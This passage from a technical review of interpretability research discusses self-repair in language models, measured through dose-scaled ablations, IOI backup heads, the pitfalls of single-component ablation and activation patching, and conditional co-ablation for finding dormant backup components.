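"Own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no information about the answer, so this contribution must come from other routes. The slope $\gamma$ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the answer through the component. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal and contributes less when that signal weakens. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal.

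Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral is a counterweight. On true statements its own term is −0.40 and its slope is also −0.40:

| Dose | Contribution predicted by the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (opposite signal) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

At a dose of 0, the line gives −0.40. Removing the core's signal would therefore make this neuron appear to compensate by 0.40 logits, even though it would still oppose the right answer half as strongly as before.

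At the more extreme doses, the neuron seems to start increasing the model's preference for the right answer. This can happen without any change in the neuron's behaviour, because the core is now pushing the model towards the wrong answer and the neuron opposes the core.

The size of this response varied greatly between models. At a dose of −1, the featured counterweight in Gemma restored 17% of the lost score on true statements and 25% on false ones. In Llama, the corresponding neuron restored only about 1% on true statements.

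### How well the line fits

The core could influence 81 of the components found in the search. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The test establishes that the 68 components respond to the core, but not that their response is linear.

To test the shape of the relationship, the researchers fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict contributions at the held-out doses of +½ and −½. The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.65 in Mistral, 0.80 in Gemma and about 0.90 in Llama and Qwen, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The typical error was within 9% of a component's range.

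A straight line is only an approximation. A slightly curved line predicted the held-back doses with about a sixth of the squared error, although allowing for the curvature typically changed the slope by less than 3%. Because the held-back doses lie between the fitted ones, they show that the response is smooth but cannot show that it is exactly linear.

The results are also averages over hundreds of pairs, so a component's average response could rise smoothly even if the component switched on at a different dose for each statement. The results are therefore evidence against a switch with one common threshold, but they do not rule out switches whose thresholds vary between statements.

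The line fitted to one large counterweight, neuron 13669 in layer 31 of Mistral, predicted the held-out doses no better than their average did. The neuron contributed −1.93 on true statements in the intact model, −1.47 at a dose of −1, and +0.23 at −3. Its response looks more delayed than proportional, although most of the change happened at a dose outside the natural range.

Outside that range, most of the other responses also stopped following their lines. Only ten of the 68 components still followed theirs beyond a dose of −1, because most responses level off once the opposite signal becomes unnaturally strong. The proportional account is therefore best supported for activations that the model could produce on its own.

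### What the weights predict

If these responses exist before any intervention, the model's weights should contain some trace of them. Later components tended to have steeper slopes when the weights they use to read the residual stream aligned more closely with the vector that a core neuron writes. The rank correlation was 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model. The same counterweights also responded in these models before instruction tuning, so the connections form during pretraining.

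Alignment predicts only how components rank by slope, not the size or sign of each slope. It also tracks a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope. A switch would also have to read the core's output, so alignment is evidence that the connection already exists but provides little evidence on whether the response is proportional.

### Where ordinary ablations fall on the scale

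Any replacement value $v$ for a core neuron's activation corresponds to a dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Zero ablation sets $v$ to 0. In the example with activations of 4 and −2, this is a dose of −0.33 on the true statement and +0.33 on the false one. If the activations were 4 and 3, the doses would be −7 and +7. So the same ablation can remove most of the signal in one pair and produce an extreme distortion in another.

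Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements. The dose for an individual pair can still be far from 0 when its two activations are close together, and it reached 5.1 in either direction in the four models.

The effect of resample ablation depends on which replacement the researcher draws. A replacement from another statement with the same truth value gives a dose near +1 and changes little, while one from a statement with the opposite truth value gives a dose near −1 and reverses the signal. The average dose may be 0 even though few individual runs have a dose close to 0.

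Researchers using these methods do not choose the dose, which varies from prompt to prompt. This variation could explain some of the irregularity that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens. However, they ablated heads on ordinary text, where passages have no natural opposites, and nobody has rescaled their results by dose.

The scale also leaves out part of what an ablation does to an attention head. A neuron's activation is a single number, so every replacement falls somewhere on the scale. A head writes a vector, and ablating it can remove information that both members of a pair share, while the dose changes only what differs between them.

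### The IOI heads

The researchers repeated the test on GPT-2 small, using the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had already mapped. The core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and each pair consisted of the same sentence with the two names exchanged. Ten heads from the published circuit are in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven fitted the proportional account, all as counterweights:

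| Head | Role given in the paper | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |

Wang and colleagues' list of backup heads does not include head 11.6. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, has the steepest slope by a factor of seven, and it was already known to weaken when its target does. The evidence for proportional backup heads is consistent, but their responses are much smaller.

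Of the three heads that did not fit, 11.10 is the easiest to explain. Its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. When the researchers controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10's response became nearly linear and almost four times as steep. Head 10.7 had been masking this response, because 11.10 responds both to the name movers and to 10.7's response to them. In an ordinary ablation 10.7 is free to respond, so the repair a researcher observes would include 11.10's curved response.

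The other two heads, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. The original knockout also removed 10.0, but 10.0 is in the same layer and cannot affect their output. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 may respond to something that 9.6 and 9.9 write regardless of which name those heads copy. Exchanging the names would preserve that signal. The increased effect of 10.1 and 10.6 in the knockout may instead have come from later MLPs or normalisation.

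The count of seven also depends on how the researchers measured contributions. With the convention from the true/false experiments, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the lines predicted held-back doses less accurately. The count is therefore less certain than the finding that head 10.7 responds strongly and most of the others respond weakly in the same direction.

### Correction between neighbouring layers

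The neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues studied also respond gradually. The next layer's opposition weakens almost linearly as the previous layer's contribution shrinks, and in some cases it turns into support when that contribution is removed completely.

A fixed rule can produce this reversal without a switch. Suppose the next layer adds 0.3 in some direction because of its other inputs, and subtracts 0.5 for each unit that the previous layer writes in that direction. With one unit present, the next layer's net output is −0.2, which partly corrects the previous layer. With two units, it is −0.7. With none, it is +0.3, so the correction has become a boost.

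Patrawala and colleagues are more cautious about what causes the boost. They say it may come from a self-repair mechanism unrelated to ordinary correction, because complete removal puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use. Their measure, cosine similarity, compares only directions, so it does not show how much of the missing contribution the next layer restored. The response weakened when they amplified a layer well beyond double its normal strength, as it did at the extremes in the dose experiments.

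To find out what a layer corrects, they calculated its Jacobian, a matrix that describes how very small changes in the layer's input change its output. They used it to identify directions that the layer cancels, leaves alone or reinforces. A value of −1 means the layer fully cancels a small addition in that direction, 0 means it does not respond, and positive values mean it amplifies the addition.

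For pairs of layers that showed correction, the values for the strongest parts of the earlier layer's output clustered near −1 and +0.5, meaning that the later layer cancelled some parts completely and strengthened others. For pairs without correction, the values clustered around 0. In the terms of the dose experiments, a single layer can be a counterweight for some signals and a relay for others.

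Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which can gather more context, removes the unsuitable ones. For example, a layer processing the "202" in "1,808,202" might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer would remove the wrong ones. They did not test this idea. If it is right, ablating the first layer would leave the next layer with fewer features to remove, and the resulting drop in its opposing output would look like compensation.

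The correction develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, had appeared by 21%, and strengthened after that. It operates on ordinary text with nothing ablated, which is good evidence that some compensating responses are part of a model's normal computation.

### Whether self-repair is only a semblance

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* goes further and argues that apparent self-repair is only the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. The experiments support this for many of the components tested, but the claim is too strong as an account of self-repair in general.

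The researchers tested the four larger models on one task with a one-word answer and selected components whose outputs related to truth or falsity. They would have missed any component without such a recognisable output, however it responded to the core. The proportion of counterweights to relays therefore applies only to the selected components. The researchers also did not compare the combined response of these components with the total self-repair in each model, so it is unclear how much of the self-repair they explain. As the paper acknowledges, its results do not rule out that a component with almost no response in the intact model could switch on after an ablation.

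Nor can one mechanism account for everything that ablation studies measure as self-repair, since normalisation also contributes when researchers delete a component.

A proportional response can also provide a real backup. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has an own term of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. These nearly cancel in the intact model, so the neuron contributes almost nothing. At a dose of 0, the line predicts that it adds 0.095 logits to the right answer. The effect is small, but the neuron produces the pattern expected of a dormant backup without a switch.

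Neuron 8773 also has a negative slope, but its own term is negative, so losing the core's signal only makes it less harmful. The slope determines how much a component appears to compensate, but the component helps without the core's signal only if its own term is positive. A proportional response therefore does not show whether the component takes over part of the function.

Measurements on the IOI task support both kinds of compensation. Gupta and colleagues found that the suppressing heads they identified in GPT-2 XL lower the correct name's advantage by 0.41 logits in the intact model, so those heads can restore at most that amount by ceasing to suppress the name. The ten-head ablation already restored 0.32 of those 0.41 logits. When they ablated twenty or more heads, the other heads and MLP layers restored at least twice as much as the suppressing heads did. Some of that response may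 come from other components suppressing the name less, but the known suppressing heads clearly can't account for all of the repair.

In the Pythia models, the amount of suppression already present helps explain how much relaxation can repair. The suppressing heads lowered the correct name's advantage by about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model. When ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct effect, relaxation offset about 73% of the loss in the smaller model and just over 10% in the larger one.

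Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models need this suppression to correct an early excess. In the four smallest Pythia models, the preference for the correct name rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. In the two largest, it peaked at the output. Suppression and excess also tended to develop together during training, but the researchers did not manipulate either, so this does not show that the excess causes the suppression.

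## Why removing one component at a time misjudges importance

Researchers often search for a circuit by ablating components one at a time and ranking them by how much damage each ablation causes. This ranking can be wrong because later components can compensate for the ablation, either by switching on or by responding in proportion to it.

### When either of two components is enough

Suppose components A and B can each raise the correct token's logit by 1, but together they still raise it by only 1. Ablating either one alone leaves the logit unchanged, because the other still supplies the whole increase. Ablating both lowers the logit by 1. A researcher who tested only one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

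The interaction between two components measures what the separate tests miss. If $L$ is the fall in the logit after an ablation, then

$$\text{interaction}(A,B) = L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

In this case the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the model instead needs both components, ablating either one lowers performance by 1, and so does ablating both, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

The table adds two cases in which A has a direct effect of 1.0 and a later component B offsets 70% of its loss.

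| Arrangement | Fall without A | Fall without B | Fall without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B is a partial backup | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B erases part of A's output | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the two middle rows, the interaction equals the self-repair, so a positive interaction is evidence of compensation but does not show which kind. Ablating B alone distinguishes the two kinds, because the logit stays the same if B is a dormant backup and rises by 0.7 if B is an eraser.

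### How uneven repair changes a ranking

If another component, C, has a direct effect of 0.5 and no repair, it ranks above A, because ablating A causes a drop of only 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.4, the circuit would include C but not A.

Repair alone doesn't cause this reversal. If later components repaired 70% of every loss, all the measured effects would shrink by the same factor and keep their order. For direct effects $d$ and repaired shares $r$, A ranks below C when

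$$d_A(1-r_A) < d_C(1-r_C)$$

Here that happens once the repair of A exceeds 50%. The amount of repair varies considerably between heads in the same layer, so ablation can easily rank two heads with similar direct effects in the wrong order.

### Which measurement is wrong

A has a direct effect of 1.0 but a total effect of 0.3. Which figure is misleading depends on where the 0.7 difference comes from.

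Ablating a component A can change the model's output by less than A's direct effect. If a backup component replaced part of A's contribution after the ablation, the total effect understates what A did in the intact model. If another component was already cancelling part of A's contribution before the ablation, the direct effect overstates A's net contribution.

If normalisation supplied the compensation, the logit fell by less than 1.0 partly because of how the component was ablated. It would have fallen by the full 1.0 if the replacement vector had kept the residual stream at its original length.

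In each case the ablation correctly measures how the logit changes when one component is replaced in a particular way, which is narrower than the component's importance. Someone who wants to delete parts of a model to make it cheaper to run needs that measurement, but it covers only one deletion at a time. In the first example, either A or B can be deleted, but not both. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) makes the same point about scores for whole layers. Removing one layer changes the inputs of the layers after it, so the damage from removing several is generally not the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

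### Overdetermined causes

In David Lewis's counterfactual account of causation, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Ablation tests for this kind of dependence. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the test's weakness with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the breakage does not depend on either throw individually. This is called overdetermination, and it matches the case in which either A or B is enough.

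If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her throw breaks the bottle, though Billy's would have broken it a moment later. This is preemption, and Mueller counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples. He argues that single ablations find the component that acts first, and that researchers can then find its backup by ablating again with the first component already removed. The first step works only if the backup compensates incompletely. If it compensates fully, removing the first component doesn't change the output, just as the bottle would still break without Suzy's throw.

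Overdetermination is harder to detect because removing any single cause has too little effect to show where to start looking. Mueller gives the example of two neurons that each push a later neuron onto the flat part of its response curve, so removing one of them hardly changes the later neuron's output. In 2024 he noted that nobody had yet demonstrated such a case in a large language model. He wrote that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable share. The interacting attention scores that Edin and colleagues later found come close to a real example.

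Removing one component at a time makes the search practical but can miss a few components. Mueller objects to this trade-off because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Single ablations would then systematically miss those kinds, making the resulting picture of the model skewed as well as incomplete. This is plausible, but he does not measure how redundancy varies between kinds of information.

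McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask whether the responsible component is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the circuit that compensates after an ablation. They suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality may help, but do not apply it. Under that theory, we can test whether something is a cause while holding some other facts as they actually were. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and only Suzy's hits it. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock missed, the bottle survives unless Suzy throws, so her throw counts as a cause.

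Freezing a backup head at its original output is a similar test, and it measures A's effect as the full 1.0. Freezing an eraser at its original −0.7 also gives 1.0, although A's net contribution was only 0.3. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding whether a component was a cause than for measuring how much it contributed.

### A hidden term in activation patching

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that ordinary activation patching combines a component's own effect with a term that depends on the rest of the model. Let $Y(x, m)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on sentence $x$ and the component's output comes from a run on sentence $m$. With a normal sentence $a$ and an altered sentence $a'$, a researcher can patch in two directions:

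$$\text{noising effect} = Y(a,a) - Y(a,a')$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(a',a) - Y(a',a')$$

Ablation is a noising test, which checks whether a component is necessary, while denoising checks whether it is sufficient. The noising effect minus the denoising effect is the "mediated interaction", which measures how much more the component contributes when the rest of the model has the normal input.

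When either A or B alone is enough, noising A has an effect of 0 because B still works. Denoising A has an effect of 1 because B does not work on the altered sentence. The mediated interaction is therefore −1, while the interaction between A and B is +1. The signs differ because A adds less when B is working, and removing A does more damage when B is already gone.

The researchers measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI sentences, using three unrelated names in the altered versions. Name mover 9.9 had the largest denoising effect, 2.58, but a noising effect of only 0.29, which ranked twelfth. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising and between 15th and 128th by noising.

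Denoising and noising miss different heads, so neither ranking is fully correct. The nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one ranks that high by denoising. The altered sentences contain no repeated name, so restoring a head that detects repetition has little effect.

The size of the mediated interaction depends on the experiment as well as on the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth network, it equals

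$$\delta_M^\top \,\bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two sentences, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the rest of the network. Similar sentences make both changes small. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task that changes one word from singular to plural. On the IOI task it was 0.92 when the altered sentence exchanged the two names and 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium it was as low as 0.15.

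The formula also implies that comparing the noising and denoising effects can miss the proportional counterweights found in larger models. If the rest of the network is linear, the curvature is zero and so is the mediated interaction. For example, a later component that always erased exactly 70% of A's output would reduce both effects to 0.3, so comparing them would not reveal the compensation.

A negative mediated interaction also does not identify which component backs up which. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 all had one, yet ablating each of them did about the same damage whether or not the name movers were present. Head 10.2 had a mediated interaction of only −0.07, but the damage from ablating it rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were also ablated. Finding this required ablating the heads together, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of components.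 The effect of ablating a set is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components.

### Redundancy and gradient rankings

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, ranked components by single ablation and by a common shortcut, the size of the loss gradient with respect to each component's weights. Ye trained small transformers with 16 heads and four MLP layers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists than they had seen in training. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting model it was −0.18.

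Some components, mostly in early layers, had large gradients but seemed to matter little when ablated individually. In the sorting models, ablating one of them lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the single ablations predict, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average loss from one component, when it should divide by the sum of the separate losses. The corrected ratio would be about 7 if the joint ablation removed two components, and lower if it removed more. The joint loss also varied from 10 to 73 points between training runs.

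Ye concludes that gradients overstate the importance of these components. But the result of removing them together suggests that single ablation understated their importance, at least as a group. Removing just the two most extreme examples from each sorting model lowered performance by 25 points on average, though this figure varied greatly. The average drop was 14 points for the two components whose importance gradients seemed to understate most.

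This is good evidence that single ablations can miss a group's importance, but weaker evidence of compensation. Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right. With this scoring, two small losses can add up to make many correct answers wrong, even if no component responds to the loss of another. Ye did not measure how the remaining components changed, and presents redundant circuits as a hypothesis.

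### Errors in the opposite direction

Ablation can also make a component look too important. Suppose component D has a direct effect of only 0.1, but the vector that replaces its output is unusual and disrupts a later component, which adds 0.6 to the measured effect. D would appear to have an effect of 0.7 and would rank above C.

Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can produce internal activations that no real input could produce, and that training does not teach a model to handle such a state sensibly. But the later component might really have needed information from D, in which case the 0.7 is a fair measure. Trying different replacements can help distinguish the two cases, since damage caused by missing information should persist across replacements, while damage caused by an odd vector should vary. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* uses the constant replacement that gives the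 lowest average loss, which reduces the second kind of damage.

Adding up the effects of removing components one at a time can also overstate the importance of a group. In *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer language model that can run layers 7 to 18 twice in succession for better predictions. They removed the second pass from one layer at a time, then from three layers together, and measured the increase in loss on 1,800 documents. The figures below are in thousandths of a nat (a unit of prediction loss) per token.

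| Layers losing their second pass | Sum of separate increases | Joint increase | Joint as share of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 33% |
| 10, 11, 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 | 18% |
| 13, 14, 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 15% |
| 16, 17, 18 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 101% |

In every group of neighbouring layers, removing all three second passes did less damage than removing just one did on average. In the four groups of spaced layers that the researchers tested, removing the second passes together did 96% to 103% of the damage obtained by adding up their separate effects.

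One possible reason is that removing a single pass leaves its neighbours with inputs they are not suited to. The training method supports this for layers 16 to 18. The model trained with five fixed settings, one of which repeats only layers 7 to 15, so removing the second passes through layers 16 to 18 together leaves an arrangement the model trained on, while removing just one of them does not. A match with a training setting cannot explain the result for layers 7 to 9, because the model never trained without those second passes while keeping the later ones. Zhang and colleagues say their results rule out treating single-layer effects as independent contributions, but they do not identify a mechanism.

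Sometimes a larger ablation undoes the harm of a smaller one. Oskin ranked parts of a model by their contribution to a prediction and removed larger and larger sets from the top of the list. Among predictions that changed at some point, 11% to 28% returned to the original answer after a further removal, depending on the model. These percentages are rough because each of the four models had only 25 to 37 such predictions. Reversals like these can mislead search methods that repeatedly halve the range of possible set sizes, because those methods rely on a changed prediction staying changed as more parts are removed. For one prediction in Llama-3.2-1B, such a search returned a set 25 parts larger than the smallest one that changed the prediction.

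The IOI task gives a clearer example. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact, and removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, those heads push the model towards the wrong name, so removing them raises the logit difference. A single number for their importance would therefore be wrong in one of the two situations.

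### When partial repair changes a circuit

Rushing and Nanda argue that these problems are less serious for circuit research than they might seem. A researcher can propose a circuit by deciding which components belong in it, without knowing their exact effects. Importance is so unevenly spread that even a large fractional error seldom changes that decision. If three heads have effects of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 and all others are below 0.02, repairing 70% of the loss reduces the measured effects of the top three to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15, which are still far above the rest.

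Head 9.9 partly supports this argument. Its measured effect was almost 90% smaller under noising than under denoising, but it still ranked twelfth of 144 heads and would easily be included in a circuit of 26. McGrath and colleagues similarly argue that automated searches still get some signal because compensation is usually incomplete.

The argument fails when repair is complete. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that complete repair can happen on narrow tasks, which circuit studies usually examine. Gupta and colleagues found it on the IOI task in their three smallest Pythia models, where no cutoff above zero would have kept the ablated heads as a group. Rushing and Nanda also accept that a researcher may wrongly include or exclude borderline components if some receive much more repair than others.

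Dormant backups are a different problem. They have almost no effect in the intact model, so ablating one alone gives the same result as ablating an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues address this by measuring each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after ablating the main heads.

Some of the evidence that importance is uneven across components comes from ablation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reports that a few heads are critical and most are dispensable. But a head whose loss is well repaired would look dispensable in ablation studies, so these studies may exaggerate how uneven importance is. McGrath and colleagues suspect that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. If so, single ablations would be least reliable for the components researchers most want to find.

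## Methods that find backups and correct for compensation

A dormant backup can look irrelevant until a researcher ablates the components it replaces. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, ablates those components and then ranks the remaining ones by how much their importance has grown.

### Conditional co-ablation

The researcher supplies a primary set, which contains components already known to perform the task, along with a list of candidates and some prompts. The prompts need no correct answers attached. The procedure has four steps:

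1. Run the model intact and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and record the further change.

A candidate's score is the size of the change in step 4 minus the size of the change in step 2. A component that matters equally in both situations scores zero, however important it is. A backup scores highly because it matters more once the primary set is gone.

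To measure the size of a change, Gong and colleagues use every token in the vocabulary. If $v_t$ is the change in the logit of token $t$ and $p_t$ is the probability that the intact model gives that token, the size is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t v_t$$

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability. Shifting every logit by the same amount counts as no change, and changes to very unlikely tokens count for little.

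Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. If ablating a candidate lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.1, the size of the change is 0.0009. If the same ablation lowers it by 0.5 after the name movers are removed, the size is 0.0225. The candidate's score is the difference, 0.0216.

The method requires two runs per candidate, plus one for the primary set and one for the intact model. With 48 prompts on one GPU, it took about 6 seconds for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

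### Why measurements on the intact model can fail

Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements on the intact model cannot distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their proof uses a toy model in which $q$ is 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its ablation. A backup outputs $b$ and an irrelevant component outputs $n$. Both outputs are normally 1, and ablation sets them to 0. The logits are

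$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,b\,]\,w$$

where $w$ is a change in the logits that favours the right answer. The irrelevant component does not appear in the formula.

| Ablated | Amount of $w$ in the logits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Backup | 1 |
| Irrelevant component | 1 |
| Primary set | 1 |
| Primary set and irrelevant component | 1 |
| Primary set and backup | 0 |

In the intact model, the two components have the same output, and ablating either one changes nothing. Both gradients are also zero, because $q = 1$ removes $b$ from the formula. Any score based on these three measurements therefore ranks the components equally. Distinguishing them requires ablating the primary set first, then measuring the effect of ablating each one.

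The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time, so it doesn't rule out finding a backup from weights, attention patterns or correlations between components. The results below show that these often reveal backups in GPT-2 small.

A second proof relates the change in a candidate's effect to its interactions with the primary set. These interactions can involve more than two components. For example, suppose any one of $A_1$, $A_2$ and $B$ is enough to raise a logit by 1. Ablating one or two of them doesn't change the logit, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Ablating all three lowers the logit by 1, which is a three-way interaction.

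Let $D(u)$ be the effect of ablating candidate $u$ in the intact model, $D_S(u)$ its effect once the primary set $S$ is gone, and $I(u,R)$ the interaction between $u$ and all the members of a group $R$ drawn from $S$. The effect of ablating $S$ and $u$ together is the sum of all the single effects and interactions among them. Subtracting the effect of ablating $S$ alone leaves only the terms that include $u$. Subtracting the effect of $u$ alone then gives

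$$D_S(u) - D(u) = \sum_{R} I(u,R)$$

The sum covers every group $R$, so for a primary set of three name movers it has seven terms: three pairwise, three three-way and one four-way. Conditional co-ablation measures their total without measuring each one. In the example above, testing $B$ with $A_1$ and then with $A_2$ would show no effect, while testing it with both already ablated would show its full effect of 1.

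The total does not show which interactions produced it, and interactions in opposite directions can cancel. The score also compares only sizes, so a head that switched from lowering the logit of "Mary" to raising it by the same amount would score zero. This could affect heads such as 11.2, which mostly favoured "John" in the intact model and later supported "Mary".

### Results on the IOI task

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set and the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the targets. Zeroing the name movers changed the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference as follows:

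| | Intact | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The known backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.16, so the backups account for only about half of the heads' total gain. The other heads include the two negative heads, which suppress "Mary" less after the ablation.

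The researchers scored each method's ranking of heads by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score from the intact model. Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their original effect, gave only 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's effect before and after the removal.

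Freezing the normalisation factors raised the AUC to 0.983, mainly by lowering the scores of heads that were not backups.

Even with a high AUC, the top of the list can include heads that are not backups. Only four of the top eight heads were known backups, and about six of the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them gave an AUC of 0.984 and placed all eight known backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction as the default, partly because division becomes unstable when the original effect is close to zero.

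The comparison also favours methods that look for growth in a head's effect, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their effects after the same knockout. To check for this bias, Gong and colleagues chose five heads that attend to the correct name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Only three of the five were on Wang and colleagues' list. Conditional co-ablation identified the five heads with an AUC of 0.983.

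Some measurements on the intact model did nearly as well or better. Ranking heads by how strongly their output size correlated with that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking by attention to the correct name gave 0.96. However, the attention measure requires knowing what a name mover does, while conditional co-ablation requires knowing only which heads to remove.

The results depend heavily on the choice of primary set. The researchers selected 16 groups from 5,000 random groups of three heads because removing them had a similar effect on the model to removing the name movers. Using these groups as primary sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40. The primary set does not have to be complete, since the strongest name mover alone gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

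### Do the selected heads carry the repair?

To test whether the selected heads were responsible for compensation, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight known backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation.

A larger loss does not necessarily mean a better list of backups. Freezing the eight heads whose outputs varied most closely with the name movers' caused a loss of 1.97, although only three were known backups. Freezing a head that normally suppresses "Mary" also increases the loss, because it prevents the head from reducing its suppression.

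The researchers also tested whether the selected heads could complete a circuit that lacked its backups. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model, then measured how much the two responses differed. The gap was 0.47 for the incomplete circuit, 0.24 after they added the top eight heads, and 0.50 when they added random heads instead. The published circuit had a gap of 0.30.

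This test is easier than Wang and colleagues' search for the knockout that exposed the largest gap. It is also not specific to backups. Eight heads, chosen only for their large effects after the name movers were removed, reduced the gap to 0.18, although only one was a known backup.

The selected heads were only a rough substitute for the known backups. Removing them along with the name movers gave logit differences that were on average 0.99 away from those obtained by removing the known backups, compared with 1.24 for random heads.

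### Other tasks and models

Only the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has a list of known backups, so Gong and colleagues tested the method differently outside that circuit. They used four types of head in GPT-2 small as primary sets, each with three kinds of prompt, for 12 cases in total. For every other head, they measured how much freezing it worsened the loss from ablating the primary set. The method's scores correlated positively with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the method predicted little of the variation in how much each head repaired.

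They also tested eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on sequences of repeated random tokens. The primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads. In every model, ablating these along with the ten highest-scoring candidates did more damage than ablating them with ten random heads. But replacing the candidates with heads chosen by ordinary gradient methods did about as much damage on average. A head can also do well on this test because it was already important in the intact model, so the results are weak evidence that the method finds backups in these models.

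### A gradient correction for cancellation

The intact-model score of 0.665 came from GradDrop, which Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) had developed in *AtP* as part of a faster way to estimate the effects of patching. Testing components individually can take an enormous amount of compute. A 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, and each would need its own run.

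Attribution patching estimates all the components' effects from gradients, using only two ordinary runs and one backward pass to calculate the gradients. Edge attribution patching does the same for connections. The estimate can be badly wrong when later components nearly cancel a component's direct effect. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and later components offset 0.9 of it, so the true total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the offset by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

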